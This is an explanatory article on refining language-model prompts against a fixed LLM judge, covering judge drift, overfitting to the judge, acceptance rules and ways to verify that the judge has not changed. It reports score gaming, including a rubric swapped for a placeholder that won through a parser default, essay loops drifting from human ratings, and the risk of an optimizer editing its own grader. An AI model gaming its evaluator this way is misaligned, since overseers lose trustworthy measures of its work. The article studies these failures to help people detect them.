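# Iterative refinement against a fixed judge: how the loop works and how to tell real improvement from drift

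## The loop and the reason for holding the judge still

Iterative refinement against a fixed judge is a method for improving a language model's outputs without retraining it. The model produces a batch of outputs, a fixed evaluator scores and comments on them, and this feedback is used to rewrite the model's instructions for the next batch. The evaluator is often a second language model, because mechanical checks capture little of what makes a summary, a contract review or an essay good. Although the loop is easy to build, its results are hard to interpret. When the score rises from round to round, the outputs may have improved, but the instructions may also have come to suit the evaluator's mistakes, the evaluator itself may have changed, or one rewrite may have been lucky.

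### The parts, in one example

Suppose an engineering office wants one-page summaries of long technical reports. It has forty reports, a language model, and half a page of instructions to state the main finding, keep the caveats, and stay under 300 words. The model that writes the summaries is the *generator*, and its weights never change. The instructions are the *strategy*, a term that also covers any other reusable text that steers the generator, such as worked examples and notes from earlier attempts. The *judge* reads each report beside its summary and returns a mark from 1 to 10 with a few lines of comment. The average mark over the forty summaries is the *judge score*, which the loop is meant to raise.

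A *reviser*, which can be another model or a person, uses the comments to write a new strategy. If the comments are about missing sample sizes, the reviser might add the line "give the sample size for every result". The generator then writes forty new summaries using the new strategy, the judge scores them, and an *acceptance rule* determines whether the new strategy replaces the current one. The simplest rule is to keep whichever strategy scored higher. One pass of generating, scoring, revising and accepting or rejecting is a *round*, and after five rounds the office has a longer instruction sheet and a higher score.

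The office, though, wants *task quality*, which is how good the summaries are by the standard the judge stands in for. Here that standard is the opinion of the engineers who have to rely on the summaries. Experts or independent tests can only estimate task quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks that a study state what its independent evaluation measures, since expert labels can be wrong too. *Judge error* is the judge score minus task quality, with both on the same scale.

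The word "judge" has to cover the whole scoring procedure: the model, its prompt, the rubric, any reference answers, the sampling settings, the parser that extracts the mark from the text, and the code that averages the marks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early prototype that shows why the parser belongs on the list. A language model rated codebases from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrote its rating instructions to bring the ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder string. With nothing to grade against, the rating model returned prose without any ratings. The evaluation code failed to parse the prose and silently defaulted to a 3 for every quality. A flat 3 was closer to the human average than the original's scattered 4s and 5s, so the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the acceptance rule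 promoted the placeholder prompt. In this loop the rating model was the generator, and the judge, which worked as specified, was the comparison code with its default score.

### Four procedures that look alike

The most familiar method similar to this loop refines a single answer. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, then criticizes and rewrites it up to four times, with the earlier drafts and criticisms in view. On a code-optimization task, the average score rose from 22.0 for the first draft to 28.8 after three rewrites. Nothing carries over to the next problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that such gains "evaporate when the episode ends". Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran a five-round loop of this type on college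 application essays and found that a model's ratings diverged from human ones. Their loop revised essays rather than reusable instructions, so the finding applies to such instructions only by analogy.

Rewriting a strategy produces a text that steers every later output, so a mistake in it can do more harm. Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can spoil a whole class of answers, while a misleading explanation in one conversation may spoil just one. An office can read the strategy, compare versions and go back to last week's. But reading it isn't enough to predict how the generator will behave, because a one-line change can alter the outputs a great deal.

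Training weights against a scorer leaves the developer with a new set of parameters, which nobody can proofread. Wahi groups weight training with prompt rewriting and with plain selection (draw several candidates, return the one that scores highest), because all three can come to favor outputs that the scorer overrates. Weight training can move a model furthest from where it began, but that does not necessarily make it the most exposed to this problem. In a small counterexample with three possible outputs, Wahi shows that the method that stays close to the starting behavior ends with the larger judge error, because its one small move is directly toward the output that the scorer overrates. So results about trained weights do not automatically apply to prompts, or the reverse.

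Some loops also revise the judge, which one can call a *co-adapting judge*. Revising a judge's prompt against fixed labels is a different arrangement. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an optimizer rewrites the instructions of a model that checks clinical notes, and labeled examples are used to score the results. That is an ordinary strategy loop in which the model under test is an evaluator. *JET* (2026) never changes the judge and the agent at the same time: it first evolves a judge program on labeled data, then locks the judge's code, parameters and calibration while a separate loop adapts the agent.

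### What goes wrong when the judge moves

A *frozen judge* is one in which none of the parts listed above changes during the loop. *Judge drift* is a change in how the judge scores the same outputs. If the summaries and the judge both change between round one and round five, either change could account for a difference in scores, so the difference doesn't show whether the summaries improved.

The effect is large enough to matter in practice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had neighboring versions of the same open-weight models score a frozen set of machine-learning research proposals under one rubric. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 made the scores more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. If that update happened halfway through a loop, the leniency would look like improvement. The move from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was worse, because the newer version gave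 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Subtracting a constant could correct a uniform shift but not a reordering, because two proposals with equal old scores can receive different new ones.

Freezing the judge is therefore primarily an experimental control. *Self-Harness* (2026) keeps the model, the evaluator and the benchmark protocol fixed so that any gain must come from edits to the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and code around the model. Freezing is also a security measure. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach, since an optimizer could otherwise raise its score by editing the grader.

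### Splitting a gain into three parts

Let Q stand for task quality, J₀ for the judge at the start and Jₜ for the judge at round t, and let Y₀ and Yₜ be the outputs at those two times. Write E₀ for the error of the original judge, so that E₀(Y) = J₀(Y) − Q(Y). Then

Jₜ(Yₜ) − J₀(Y₀) = [Q(Yₜ) − Q(Y₀)] + [E₀(Yₜ) − E₀(Y₀)] + [Jₜ(Yₜ) − J₀(Yₜ)]

The left side is the gain the office sees. The right side is the sum of the real improvement, the growth in the original judge's error, and the judge drift. Adding and subtracting J₀(Yₜ) on the left, then replacing J₀ with Q + E₀, gives the right side. This is only arithmetic, so it holds for any judge, provided that judge score and task quality share a scale.

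Some invented numbers for the summarizing office:

| | First summaries (Y₀) | Round-five summaries (Yₜ) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task quality | 5.8 | 5.9 | +0.1 |
| Score from the original judge | 6.0 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| Error of the original judge | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Score from the changed judge | not scored | 7.2 | |

The office recorded a score of 6.0 at the start and now records 7.2, an apparent gain of 1.2. Of that gain, 0.1 (one twelfth) is real improvement and 0.2 is growth in the original judge's error. The remaining 0.9 is drift, the difference between 7.2 and the 6.3 that the original judge would have given the same summaries.

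The 0.2 is *overfitting to the judge*, a rise in judge score that comes from growing judge error and not from task quality. A constant error doesn't count, because a judge that marks everything half a point too high raises both scores equally, and the half point cancels. The loop can also overfit while the work gets worse. If task quality had fallen to 5.6 with the original judge still at 6.3, the change in task quality would be −0.2 and the change in judge error +0.5. Keeping whatever scores well is enough to cause overfitting, even if the reviser knows nothing about the judge's weakness.

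The size of the drift term depends on which outputs are used to measure it. The identity uses the round-five summaries, which gives a drift of 0.9. Suppose the changed judge would have given the first summaries 6.6. Measured on those, drift is 0.6, and the remaining 0.6 of the gain is a rise under the changed judge. Both splits add up to the same gain, but they differ because changing the judge raised scores more for the round-five summaries than for the first ones. Real judges also shift unevenly. In Zhang and Yang's experiments, Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on a constructed set of proposals, but only 0.11 stricter on a broader pool, where the interval included zero.

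Scores also contain sampling noise because the generator and the judge can both answer differently on a second run, so a difference of 0.1 may be due to chance.

### What freezing leaves in place

With a frozen judge, Jₜ and J₀ are the same and the drift term is zero. The office would have seen a score of 6.3 in round five, an apparent gain of 0.3. That is much closer to the real gain than 1.2, but two thirds of it is still overfitting, and the office could not work out that proportion from the scores alone. Freezing the judge doesn't reduce the overfitting, because the judge's blind spots stay where they were and each round gives the reviser another chance to hit one. For example, Wahi's placeholder rubric won even though the scoring code had not changed.

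Telling the remaining terms apart takes evidence from outside the loop. An *anchor set* is a group of fixed outputs with fixed human labels that the current judge re-scores from time to time. A change in the product cannot affect these items, so apart from noise, only a change in the judge can move their scores. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) bases a monitoring method on this fact. *Held-out cases* are task inputs, such as reports the office set aside, that neither the reviser nor the acceptance rule uses. They can expose a strategy that only memorized the forty working reports. But if the same judge marks them, a shortcut that earns undeserved scores on the working reports can do so again. To catch such shortcuts, the office needs a *second judge*, an evaluator that checks the loop's gains but gives it no feedback.

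A *stateless judge* scores each output in a fresh context that contains nothing from earlier rounds. If the judge's prompt instead accumulates past drafts and comments, the same summary could receive different scores in rounds one and five, even with the model and rubric frozen, so drift can return.

### The case for a judge that changes

Freezing the judge has drawbacks. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against professional codes of ethics, freezes its judge's model, prompt template and field list before collecting any human labels, and it acknowledges that if the frozen prompt is wrong, the error persists to the end of the campaign. *J-Zero* (2026) argues that a fixed judge puts a ceiling on performance, so it trains the judge along with the models being judged. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports that an evaluator gained more from training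 on the current model's responses than from more training on the original model's, which could even make the evaluator worse. In terms of the identity, the latter two projects update the judge to shrink its error on the outputs the loop now produces, and they accept a drift term in exchange.

The most careful way to revise a judge keeps it fixed most of the time. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) divide a search over agent programs into epochs, and one frozen evaluator grades every agent within an epoch. Between epochs, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if it performs better on a fixed, held-out set of human or objective labels. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because mixing old and new scores would combine two different objectives. On a software-engineering benchmark, the resulting coding agent passed 82.1%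 of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the fixed-evaluator search. Iacob and colleagues credit the gain to an evolving code reviewer that the search added as an extra signal, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of revising a judge from the benefit of adding another. *Reward Engine* (2026) similarly keeps its reward frozen during use and changes it only between rounds.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Iacob and colleagues treat their running scores as comparable across epochs only where those scores rest on fixed labels. Their paper-writing agents have no such labels, so the researchers name a winner in each epoch and have fixed outside judges compare the winners afterwards. A co-adapting loop therefore still needs some fixed judge to show that a later round beat an earlier one. Chen and colleagues' main distinction is similarly between bounded refinement against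 a fixed external evaluator and open-ended self-improvement, in which the criteria also change.

### From prompts to agents

The parts of the loop were published in 2023. Self-Refine appeared in March. In May, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, applied criticism to a reusable prompt. A model described the flaws in the prompt behind a batch of errors, and a second step edited the prompt to remove those flaws. In September, *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) described a model that proposed new instructions after reading earlier ones and their scores. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that methods based on written criticism often help, but that the analogy to a mathematical gradient does not accurately explain how they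 behave.

By 2026, projects were revising the whole harness rather than just a prompt, and some were revising the agent's source code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop in which each step edits the last accepted version of the agent's program, while the tasks and the outer selection rule stay fixed. *Rehearse* (2026) starts from the simplest form of automated research, which is to propose a change, run a full training job, and keep the change if the metric improves. The volume of work has also grown quickly, and 74% of the papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues date from 2026.

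The kind of judge changed as well. Pryzant and colleagues scored their prompts using F1, a standard accuracy formula, and a file of labels, both of which stay the same without any effort. Keeping a judge the same takes effort when it is built on a hosted language model because, as Li notes, the provider can replace the model version without announcing it.

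## One round, step by step

Each round of the summarizing office's loop starts with a strategy S and ends with either S or a replacement, S′. The procedure has nine steps, and the office does the first one only once.

1. Split the cases. The office divides its forty working reports into 25 training cases, which the reviser may learn from, and 15 validation cases, which the acceptance rule uses. It sets further reports aside as held-out cases.
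2. Generate. The generator takes S and a batch of training reports and returns one summary per report.
3. Score. The judge takes each report with its summary and returns a mark.
4. Collect feedback. The loop's code joins each summary to its mark and the judge's comments.
5. Diagnose. The reviser reads S and the low-scoring records and returns an explanation of the failures.
6. Draft. The reviser takes S and the explanation and returns S′.
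7. Re-run. The generator summarizes the validation reports twice, using S and then S′, and the judge marks both sets.
8. Accept or roll back. The acceptance rule takes the two sets of marks and returns S or S′.
9. Log. The loop's code stores both strategies, every output and mark, and the decision.

### Where the steps break

A split fails when it leaves too few cases. Wahi, who ran loops of this kind on contract and compliance reviews, used suites of 9 to 100 cases. Re-running an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case, but in a suite of 17, one case changes the result by almost six percentage points.

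Generation can fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the writing. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran models on local machines, where some calls timed out. They warn that a strategy can affect whether a call finishes as well as whether the answer is right. Scoring fails when the labels are wrong. In one of Wahi's pipelines, the loading code flipped some of the human reviewers' decisions, and a corrupted label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. Collecting only the failures, as Pryzant and colleagues do, gives the reviser no evidence of which lines of the strategy were producing good scores.

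Pryzant and colleagues also give examples of faulty diagnoses and drafts. In one, a model prompted to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules, missed a message asking for child-grooming techniques. The diagnosis was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, but the rewritten prompt covered only child grooming. In another, "Yes" meant a lie in the original prompt but a true statement in the rewrite. The labels had not changed, so a model that followed the rewrite perfectly would have scored close to zero. Drafts also tend to grow. A comparison cited in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) found prompts up to 14.7 times their original length.

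The re-run is meant to catch such drafts, but it only works if both strategies are run on the same cases. If S keeps an old mark from a harder batch, S′ will look better even if it is no improvement.

After a rollback, the loop can either discard the draft or use its failures to guide the next one. Wahi's system sends the newly failed cases back for another diagnosis and allows three attempts before restoring the last good prompt. Separate model calls handle diagnosis, drafting and approval. An incomplete log can rule out later checks. Giummarra and colleagues could not compare some of their gains with what chance would produce because they had not saved the necessary distribution.

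### What the judge has to see

A judge that reads a summary without the report can notice clumsy prose but not contradictions between the two. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured what happens when a model revises its work on the advice of such a judge.

In Kumar and colleagues' main experiment, two small open models wrote 1,080 responses to prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose constraints a program can check, such as length or required keywords. The responses had to satisfy 1,664 constraints in total. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported defects in each response, the model that wrote it revised it once, and the program checked the result. The researchers kept the judge out of the final scoring because, if the judge that gives feedback and the judge that scores share errors, those errors can be counted as improvement.

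| What the writing model received | Constraints passing |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet (before revision) | 84% |
| Report from a judge shown only the response | 70% |
| Report from a judge also shown the instruction | 88% |
| The same, restricted to identifiers of failed constraints | 85% |
| No report, only an order to revise | 87% |
| The checking program's own list of failures | 90% |

The blind judge's reports lowered the pass rate by 14.5 percentage points (interval 12.3 to 16.8). With the reports, the model repaired about as many constraints as it did without them (90 versus 98), but it broke many more that had been satisfied (331 versus 56). The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331. The model broke the other 146, which the judge had not mentioned, while editing something else. On a subset of 300 responses, three rounds of blind feedback lowered the pass rate from 85.1% to 73.1%,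 then 70.6%, then 68.3%.

To address the objection that few people would deploy a judge that cannot see the task at all, Kumar and colleagues ran an exploratory version in which the judge saw the user's request without its constraints, as if those were in a separate system prompt. The pass rate still fell by 8.0 points. With a different judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the pass rate fell by 9.2 points in the fully blind version.

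The results on their other two datasets are less clear. On a question-answering set, where the blind judge saw the question but not the source, correct answers fell from 77% to 73%, but an instruction to revise without a report also lowered them to 74%. On arithmetic problems, the instruction without a report was the most harmful condition, lowering correct answers from 88% to 69%, compared with 85% for the blind judge. So part of the damage comes from revising work that was already right.

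Unlike the office's loop, theirs edits individual answers rather than a reusable strategy. It also has no acceptance rule (step 8), so every revision replaced the original, however bad. Such a rule would have blocked many of those losses if it had used the checking program, but probably fewer if it had used the same blind judge.

The judge may not need the whole source. On answers written from retrieved passages, giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its recall (the share of human-marked errors it found). A reference answer is a poor substitute for the source when many answers are acceptable. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, although a reference did help on questions with one right answer. For the office, this suggests giving the judge the report, or the passages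 nearest to each claim, and leaving out last year's "ideal" summary.

### Breaking a vague goal into requirements

A judge asked "is this a good summary?" has to decide what counts as good, even when it can see the report. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) split up the question before the loop begins by having one model turn the user's request into a list of yes-or-no requirements. For a chart, these might include "is it a scatter plot?" and "does it have a title?". The judge answers each question with 0 or 1 and adds written suggestions, and the score is the average of the answers. Their system, MADE, keeps four candidate solutions at a time and improves them over three iterations.

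On DevAI, a set of software-development tasks, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% for the best first attempt to 61.9% after the iterations, but the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.6% to 1.8%. The abstract compares the 61.9% with 39.9%, the score of a rival system, GPT-Pilot. On the hard half of an instruction-following benchmark, the share of outputs meeting every constraint rose from 72% for a single attempt to 95%.

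Two of the four benchmarks are weaker evidence because the judge agent also supplied the reported score. Zhao and colleagues found that the judge's repeated marks were largely consistent, even with its randomness turned up, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Agreement between the marks was 0.895 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They did not run the system without the list of requirements, so the gains don't show how much the splitting contributed.

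The list of requirements is part of the judge, so it has to stay fixed too. MADE writes it once, before the first generation. If a requirement is missing from the list, a revision can stop meeting it without losing marks. Clearer requirements also may not be enough. When Kumar and colleagues asked their judge whether a response satisfied every constraint, instead of whether it was good, false alarms on satisfied constraints fell from 55.3% to 40.5%, but the revised responses were no better.

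### How much the feedback tells the reviser

Judges return feedback in four main forms. For one of the office's summaries, they might look like this:

| Form | Example | What the reviser still doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One number | 6 out of 10 | What is wrong |
| Scores by criterion | Finding 1, caveats 0, length 1 | Which caveat is missing |
| Written critique | "Omits that the test covered only six beams" | Whether the comment is right, and how much it matters |
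| Pairwise preference | The new summary beats the old one | Why, and whether either is any good |

One way to compare these kinds of feedback is in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer with even odds. A mark from 1 to 5 carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. A list of k yes-or-no criteria carries up to k bits, and a pairwise verdict carries at most one. Real judges provide less than the maximum. When Kumar and colleagues had their judge mark 298 responses from 1 to 5, it gave 192 of them a 5, which reduced the information to 1.56 bits per mark.

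Written suggestions seem to help. When Zhao and colleagues removed them from their loop and passed on only the numeric score, performance on a chart-drawing benchmark fell from 59.85 to 54.30, which was still above the 46.20 from a single attempt.

But more specific feedback does not always work better. Kumar and colleagues sent the same judge's findings to the writing model in different forms, on their subset of 300 responses. A bare number raised the pass rate by 3.6 points, free text by 5.9, and a list of the constraints the judge considered broken by only 1.3. Telling the model to revise, without any report, also raised it by 5.9. The list did badly because it wrongly included 60.5% of the satisfied constraints, compared with 51.9% for free text. The checking program's list wrongly included only 1.2% and raised the pass rate by 7.4 points. So specific feedback is worth giving only when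 it is accurate. Kumar and colleagues noticed this pattern after their original prediction had failed, and they present it as a description that fits their data.

### Four ways to use the feedback

**ProTeGi**, the 2023 method of Pryzant and colleagues, runs a prompt on 64 examples and collects the errors in groups of four. Each group yields four written criticisms, or "gradients", and each criticism yields one edited prompt. Paraphrases add more variants. The method then keeps the four best prompts, called the *beam*, for the next of its six steps. To find them with fewer test runs, it uses a *bandit* algorithm, which gives most of the runs to the candidates that look promising so far. On jailbreak detection, with a budget of 50 runs per prompt, the bandit algorithm reached a test score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 when every candidate received equal testing. Test scores peaked after about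 three steps on all four datasets. Pryzant and colleagues suspect that the prompts overfit or the search got stuck.

**OPRO**, the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, also dates from 2023. It gives the reviser a few sample problems and the earlier instructions with their scores, sorted from worst to best, but no criticism. Each step produces up to eight new instructions. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) prints one such list for school arithmetic, in which "The solution to this involves" has 37 points, "The answer is" has 51, and "Let's solve the problem" has 72. The reviser has to infer what the better instructions have in common, and the effect of wording can be hard to predict. In the original experiments, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8, while a longer instruction to work step by step scored 58.8. The best instruction the search found scored 80.2.

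**GEPA** (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written feedback with a more varied pool of prompts. It takes one prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training cases. A model then reads the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning, the score and any text the evaluation produced, such as compiler errors or failed rubric items. It uses this record to write a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than its parent on that batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on every validation case.

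GEPA picks the next parent in an unusual way. It keeps each prompt that has the best score on at least one validation case, then removes any prompt if another scores at least as well on every case and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form the *Pareto set*. GEPA draws a parent from this set at random, favoring prompts that lead on more cases, and at the end it returns the prompt with the best average score. Across six benchmarks, the average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini.

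Later results are more mixed. Giummarra and colleagues ran the official GEPA code in 2026 on two newer models. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents, and with Qwen the search returned the starting prompt unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues had seen their largest gains on HotpotQA, but their system had to search for the documents. Giummarra and colleagues supplied the paragraphs, which may have reduced how much a better prompt could help.

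The ranking of optimizers is also unsettled. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA gained about twice as much as MIPROv2, an optimizer that searches for instructions and worked examples together. *PrefPO* (2026), which introduces a rival method, reported averages on nine reasoning tasks of 0.875 for PrefPO, 0.873 for MIPROv2 and 0.870 for GEPA. Prompts also don't always carry over to other models. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, but *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that hand-written prompts beat GEPA's final prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An office that replaces its generator will probably need to run the loop again.

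Most of this evidence comes from tasks with answer keys or mechanical checks, so it shows how well the search works but provides little information about language-model judges. The **Prompt Duel Optimizer** is closer to the office's case because it needs no labels. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) have a judge compare the outputs of two prompts on the same input and pick the better one. They chose comparisons over marks because judges often use the same mark to mean different things.

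Comparing every pair of prompts on every input would take too many duels, so the optimizer chooses which one to run next. It records each pair's wins and losses and uses them to estimate a range of plausible win rates, which narrows as the pair completes more duels. It draws a random win rate from each range and picks a prompt that beats most of the others in this draw. It then uses a second draw to pick an opponent that could still turn out to be better. Every so often, a model rewrites the current leader and adds the result to the pool. The final winner, called the *Copeland winner*, is the prompt that beats the largest number of rivals more than half the time.

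This method beat the other label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. One of the three exceptions was a geometry task, where the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, caused the failure. When two prompts led to different answers, it picked the right one only 59% of the time, compared with 89% on an object-tracking task. In a test with 20 prompts of known accuracy, an infallible judge would have put the best prompt in the lead by the fourth round. With the Llama judge on geometry, the leading prompt stayed around sixth to eighth in actual accuracy, however many duels were run. Replacing Llama with Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the judge's accuracy on the geometry comparisons to 87%. Better allocation of duels removes chance errors, but it doesn't correct a judge's consistent preference for a wrong answer.

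### The same candidate under different acceptance rules

Suppose the office checks a revision, S′, on five validation reports. The current strategy, S, scores 6 on every one, for an average of 6.0. S′ scores 5, 5, 5, 8 and 8, for an average of 6.2. Whether the office keeps S′ depends on its rule for accepting revisions.

| Rule | Decision on S′ | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep if no worse | Accept | 6.2 is at least 6.0 |
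| Keep if better by 0.3 | Reject | The gain is only 0.2 |
| Keep a population (Pareto set) | Keep both | S leads on three reports, S′ on two |
| Run a tournament | Reject | S′ loses three of five comparisons |

The tournament row assumes that the judge prefers whichever summary it would score higher. A verdict doesn't record the size of a win, so three small declines outweigh two large improvements.

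Wahi uses the first rule and keeps a patch if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall. This lets through harmless edits, but also edits that only lengthen the prompt. Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA alongside SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a reusable instruction file. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it strictly improves the score. If S′ had scored 7 instead of 8 on the last report, the two averages would tie at 6.0, and Wahi's rule would accept a revision that SkillOpt's would reject. Requiring a minimum margin of improvement protects against small lucky gains, but it also rejects small real ones. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) adds a check at the end of the search and returns to the starting prompts unless the optimized ones beat them on the validation cases.

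Keeping a population postpones the choice between S and S′. S′ evidently contains something useful for the last two reports, and a later revision might combine it with whatever S does well on the other three. In GEPA's random draw, S would become the next parent with a probability of 60% and S′ with 40%. Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones on four benchmarks using Qwen3 8B. Always revising the top scorer gained 6.05 points on average, a beam of four gained 5.11, and GEPA's draw from the Pareto set gained 12.44. On one instruction-following benchmark, the top-scorer rule ended 6.5 points below the starting prompt. Keeping a population requires more testing, and most of GEPA's budget goes to validation runs that give the reviser no feedback.

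A stricter rule does not guarantee that the accepted revision is better. On HotpotQA with Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt accepted one of 20 proposed edits. That edit raised the score on the validation cases from 0.620 to 0.776, a gain large enough to meet almost any required margin. On new questions, the resulting instructions scored 3.2 points below the one-line prompt the experiment started from.

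## Verifying that the judge has not changed

Freezing the judge removes the drift term only if every part of the judge stays the same. To check this, the summarizing office can compare the parts with a record from before round one, and it can have the judge rescore old summaries to see whether the marks change. The record would be enough if the office controlled every part, but an office that rents its judge from a provider does not.

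### What to fix and record

A reported score depends on more than a model and a prompt. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, add the choice of cases, the decoding settings, the parser and the rule that combines verdicts. The office's record could look like this:

| Part | What to store | How a change could slip in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Hash of the weights, or the provider's dated snapshot name | The provider alters the model behind the same name |
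| Prompt and rubric | The exact text, including the order of the fields in the reply | Someone tidies the wording |
| Reference answers | The file, with a version number | Someone corrects an answer in round three |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (the amount of randomness), seeds, maximum reply length | A software update changes a default |
| Context | Everything the model receives besides the prompt | Comments from earlier rounds stay in the conversation |
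| Parser | The code and its library versions | A new reply format confuses it |
| Default values | What the code does with a missing or unreadable mark | Failures turn into ordinary marks |
| Averaging code | Weights, ties, treatment of missing marks | Dropping difficult cases raises the average |

The prompt has to stay the same word for word, because a rewording that keeps the meaning can still change the scores. Zhang and Yang paraphrased their rubric for Mistral-Small 3.2, which had given about 90% of the 48 proposals in a test set the same score. With the paraphrase, the share receiving the most common score fell to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. The order of the reply matters too. Wahi kept the rubric the same but asked a judge of code quality to give its reasons before its score instead of after. Exact agreement with the reference labels rose from 42.6% to 51.9%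 across 54 codebases, although a calibrated model, not a person, had supplied 39 of the 54 labels.

The maximum reply length matters because a reply that is cut off too early contains no mark. In a code-review test by Zhang and Yang, the older Qwen judge hit a limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in 29 of 144 replies. Users can't control some other settings. When the same researchers used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as judges, the provider's interface rejected their temperature setting, so both models ran on whatever default the provider had chosen.

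### What a matching hash proves

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same one. If the rubric file has the same hash in round five as in round one, its contents are the same.

Zhang and Yang hashed their settings, prompts and analysis code before each stage of their experiment produced any scores. This lets a reader check that they didn't change the prompts or the analysis after seeing the results.

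A matching hash doesn't show that the program used the file. The office might hash the right rubric while its code loads an old copy from another folder. It is safer for the code to hash the text it is about to send and log the hash beside the score. A mismatch doesn't prove that the scoring changed, since someone may only have corrected a typo in a code comment.

An office that runs an open-weight model can hash the weights and keep a copy. With a commercial model, it can hash its prompt but not the model. A dated name such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 is the provider's assurance that the model stays the same, but the customer has no weights to check. For this reason, Zhang and Yang kept their comparisons of hosted models out of their main tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that can be made to a deployed model, including further training, a new system prompt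 and *quantization*, which stores the weights at lower precision to reduce computing costs.

Some services return the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words. Customers can sometimes use these to detect such changes from outside, because the probabilities shift when the weights do. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that simple statistics on the probabilities can detect a single step of further training, but that outsiders do not monitor most of these services. The method can also detect changes too small to affect any mark, so the office still has to test the marks themselves.

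### Unreadable replies

Comparing hashes would not have caught the problem in Wahi's prototype, because the scoring code never changed. The code scored unreadable replies as 3s, and a gutted rating prompt won because the loop reached that branch more often.

A program that always gives the same score can have a lower error than a model that tries to rate the code. Suppose experts rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient model rates them 4, 4 and 5. The model's errors are 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.33. A program that always answers 3, without reading any code, has errors of 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. Both averages are correct, so an acceptance rule based only on error will keep the program. In Wahi's case, only a human audit caught the problem.

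The office should therefore treat error handling as part of the judge and count how often it runs. The parser can label each reply as readable or unreadable, and the log can show the number of unreadable replies beside each average. Leaving unreadable replies out of the average does not fully solve the problem, because the average over the remaining reports goes up if the hardest reports produce most of those replies.

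The opposite failure occurred in another of Wahi's loops, where a rewritten prompt asked for a list but the scoring script expected a different data structure. The answers were correct, but the script crashed on them, which could give a sound revision a pass rate of zero. Wahi's system now applies each revision provisionally and checks that the prompt still parses and that its declared output format is unchanged. It does not score revisions that fail this check.

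Without the raw replies, nobody can investigate a parsing problem afterwards. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Their code recorded an unreadable first verdict as "A" and replaced later unreadable verdicts with the previous one. For one pair of judges, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first verdict and the last. They had saved the verdicts but not the replies or whether the parser could read them, so they could not tell how much of the rise came from debate and how much from replies that became readable. They now recommend reporting the parser's success rate and its fallback rule with every result.

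### Scoring the same outputs twice

To recognize drift, the office needs to know how much the marks vary when nothing has changed. It can measure this on the day it freezes the judge by having the judge score the same forty summaries twice in fresh contexts.

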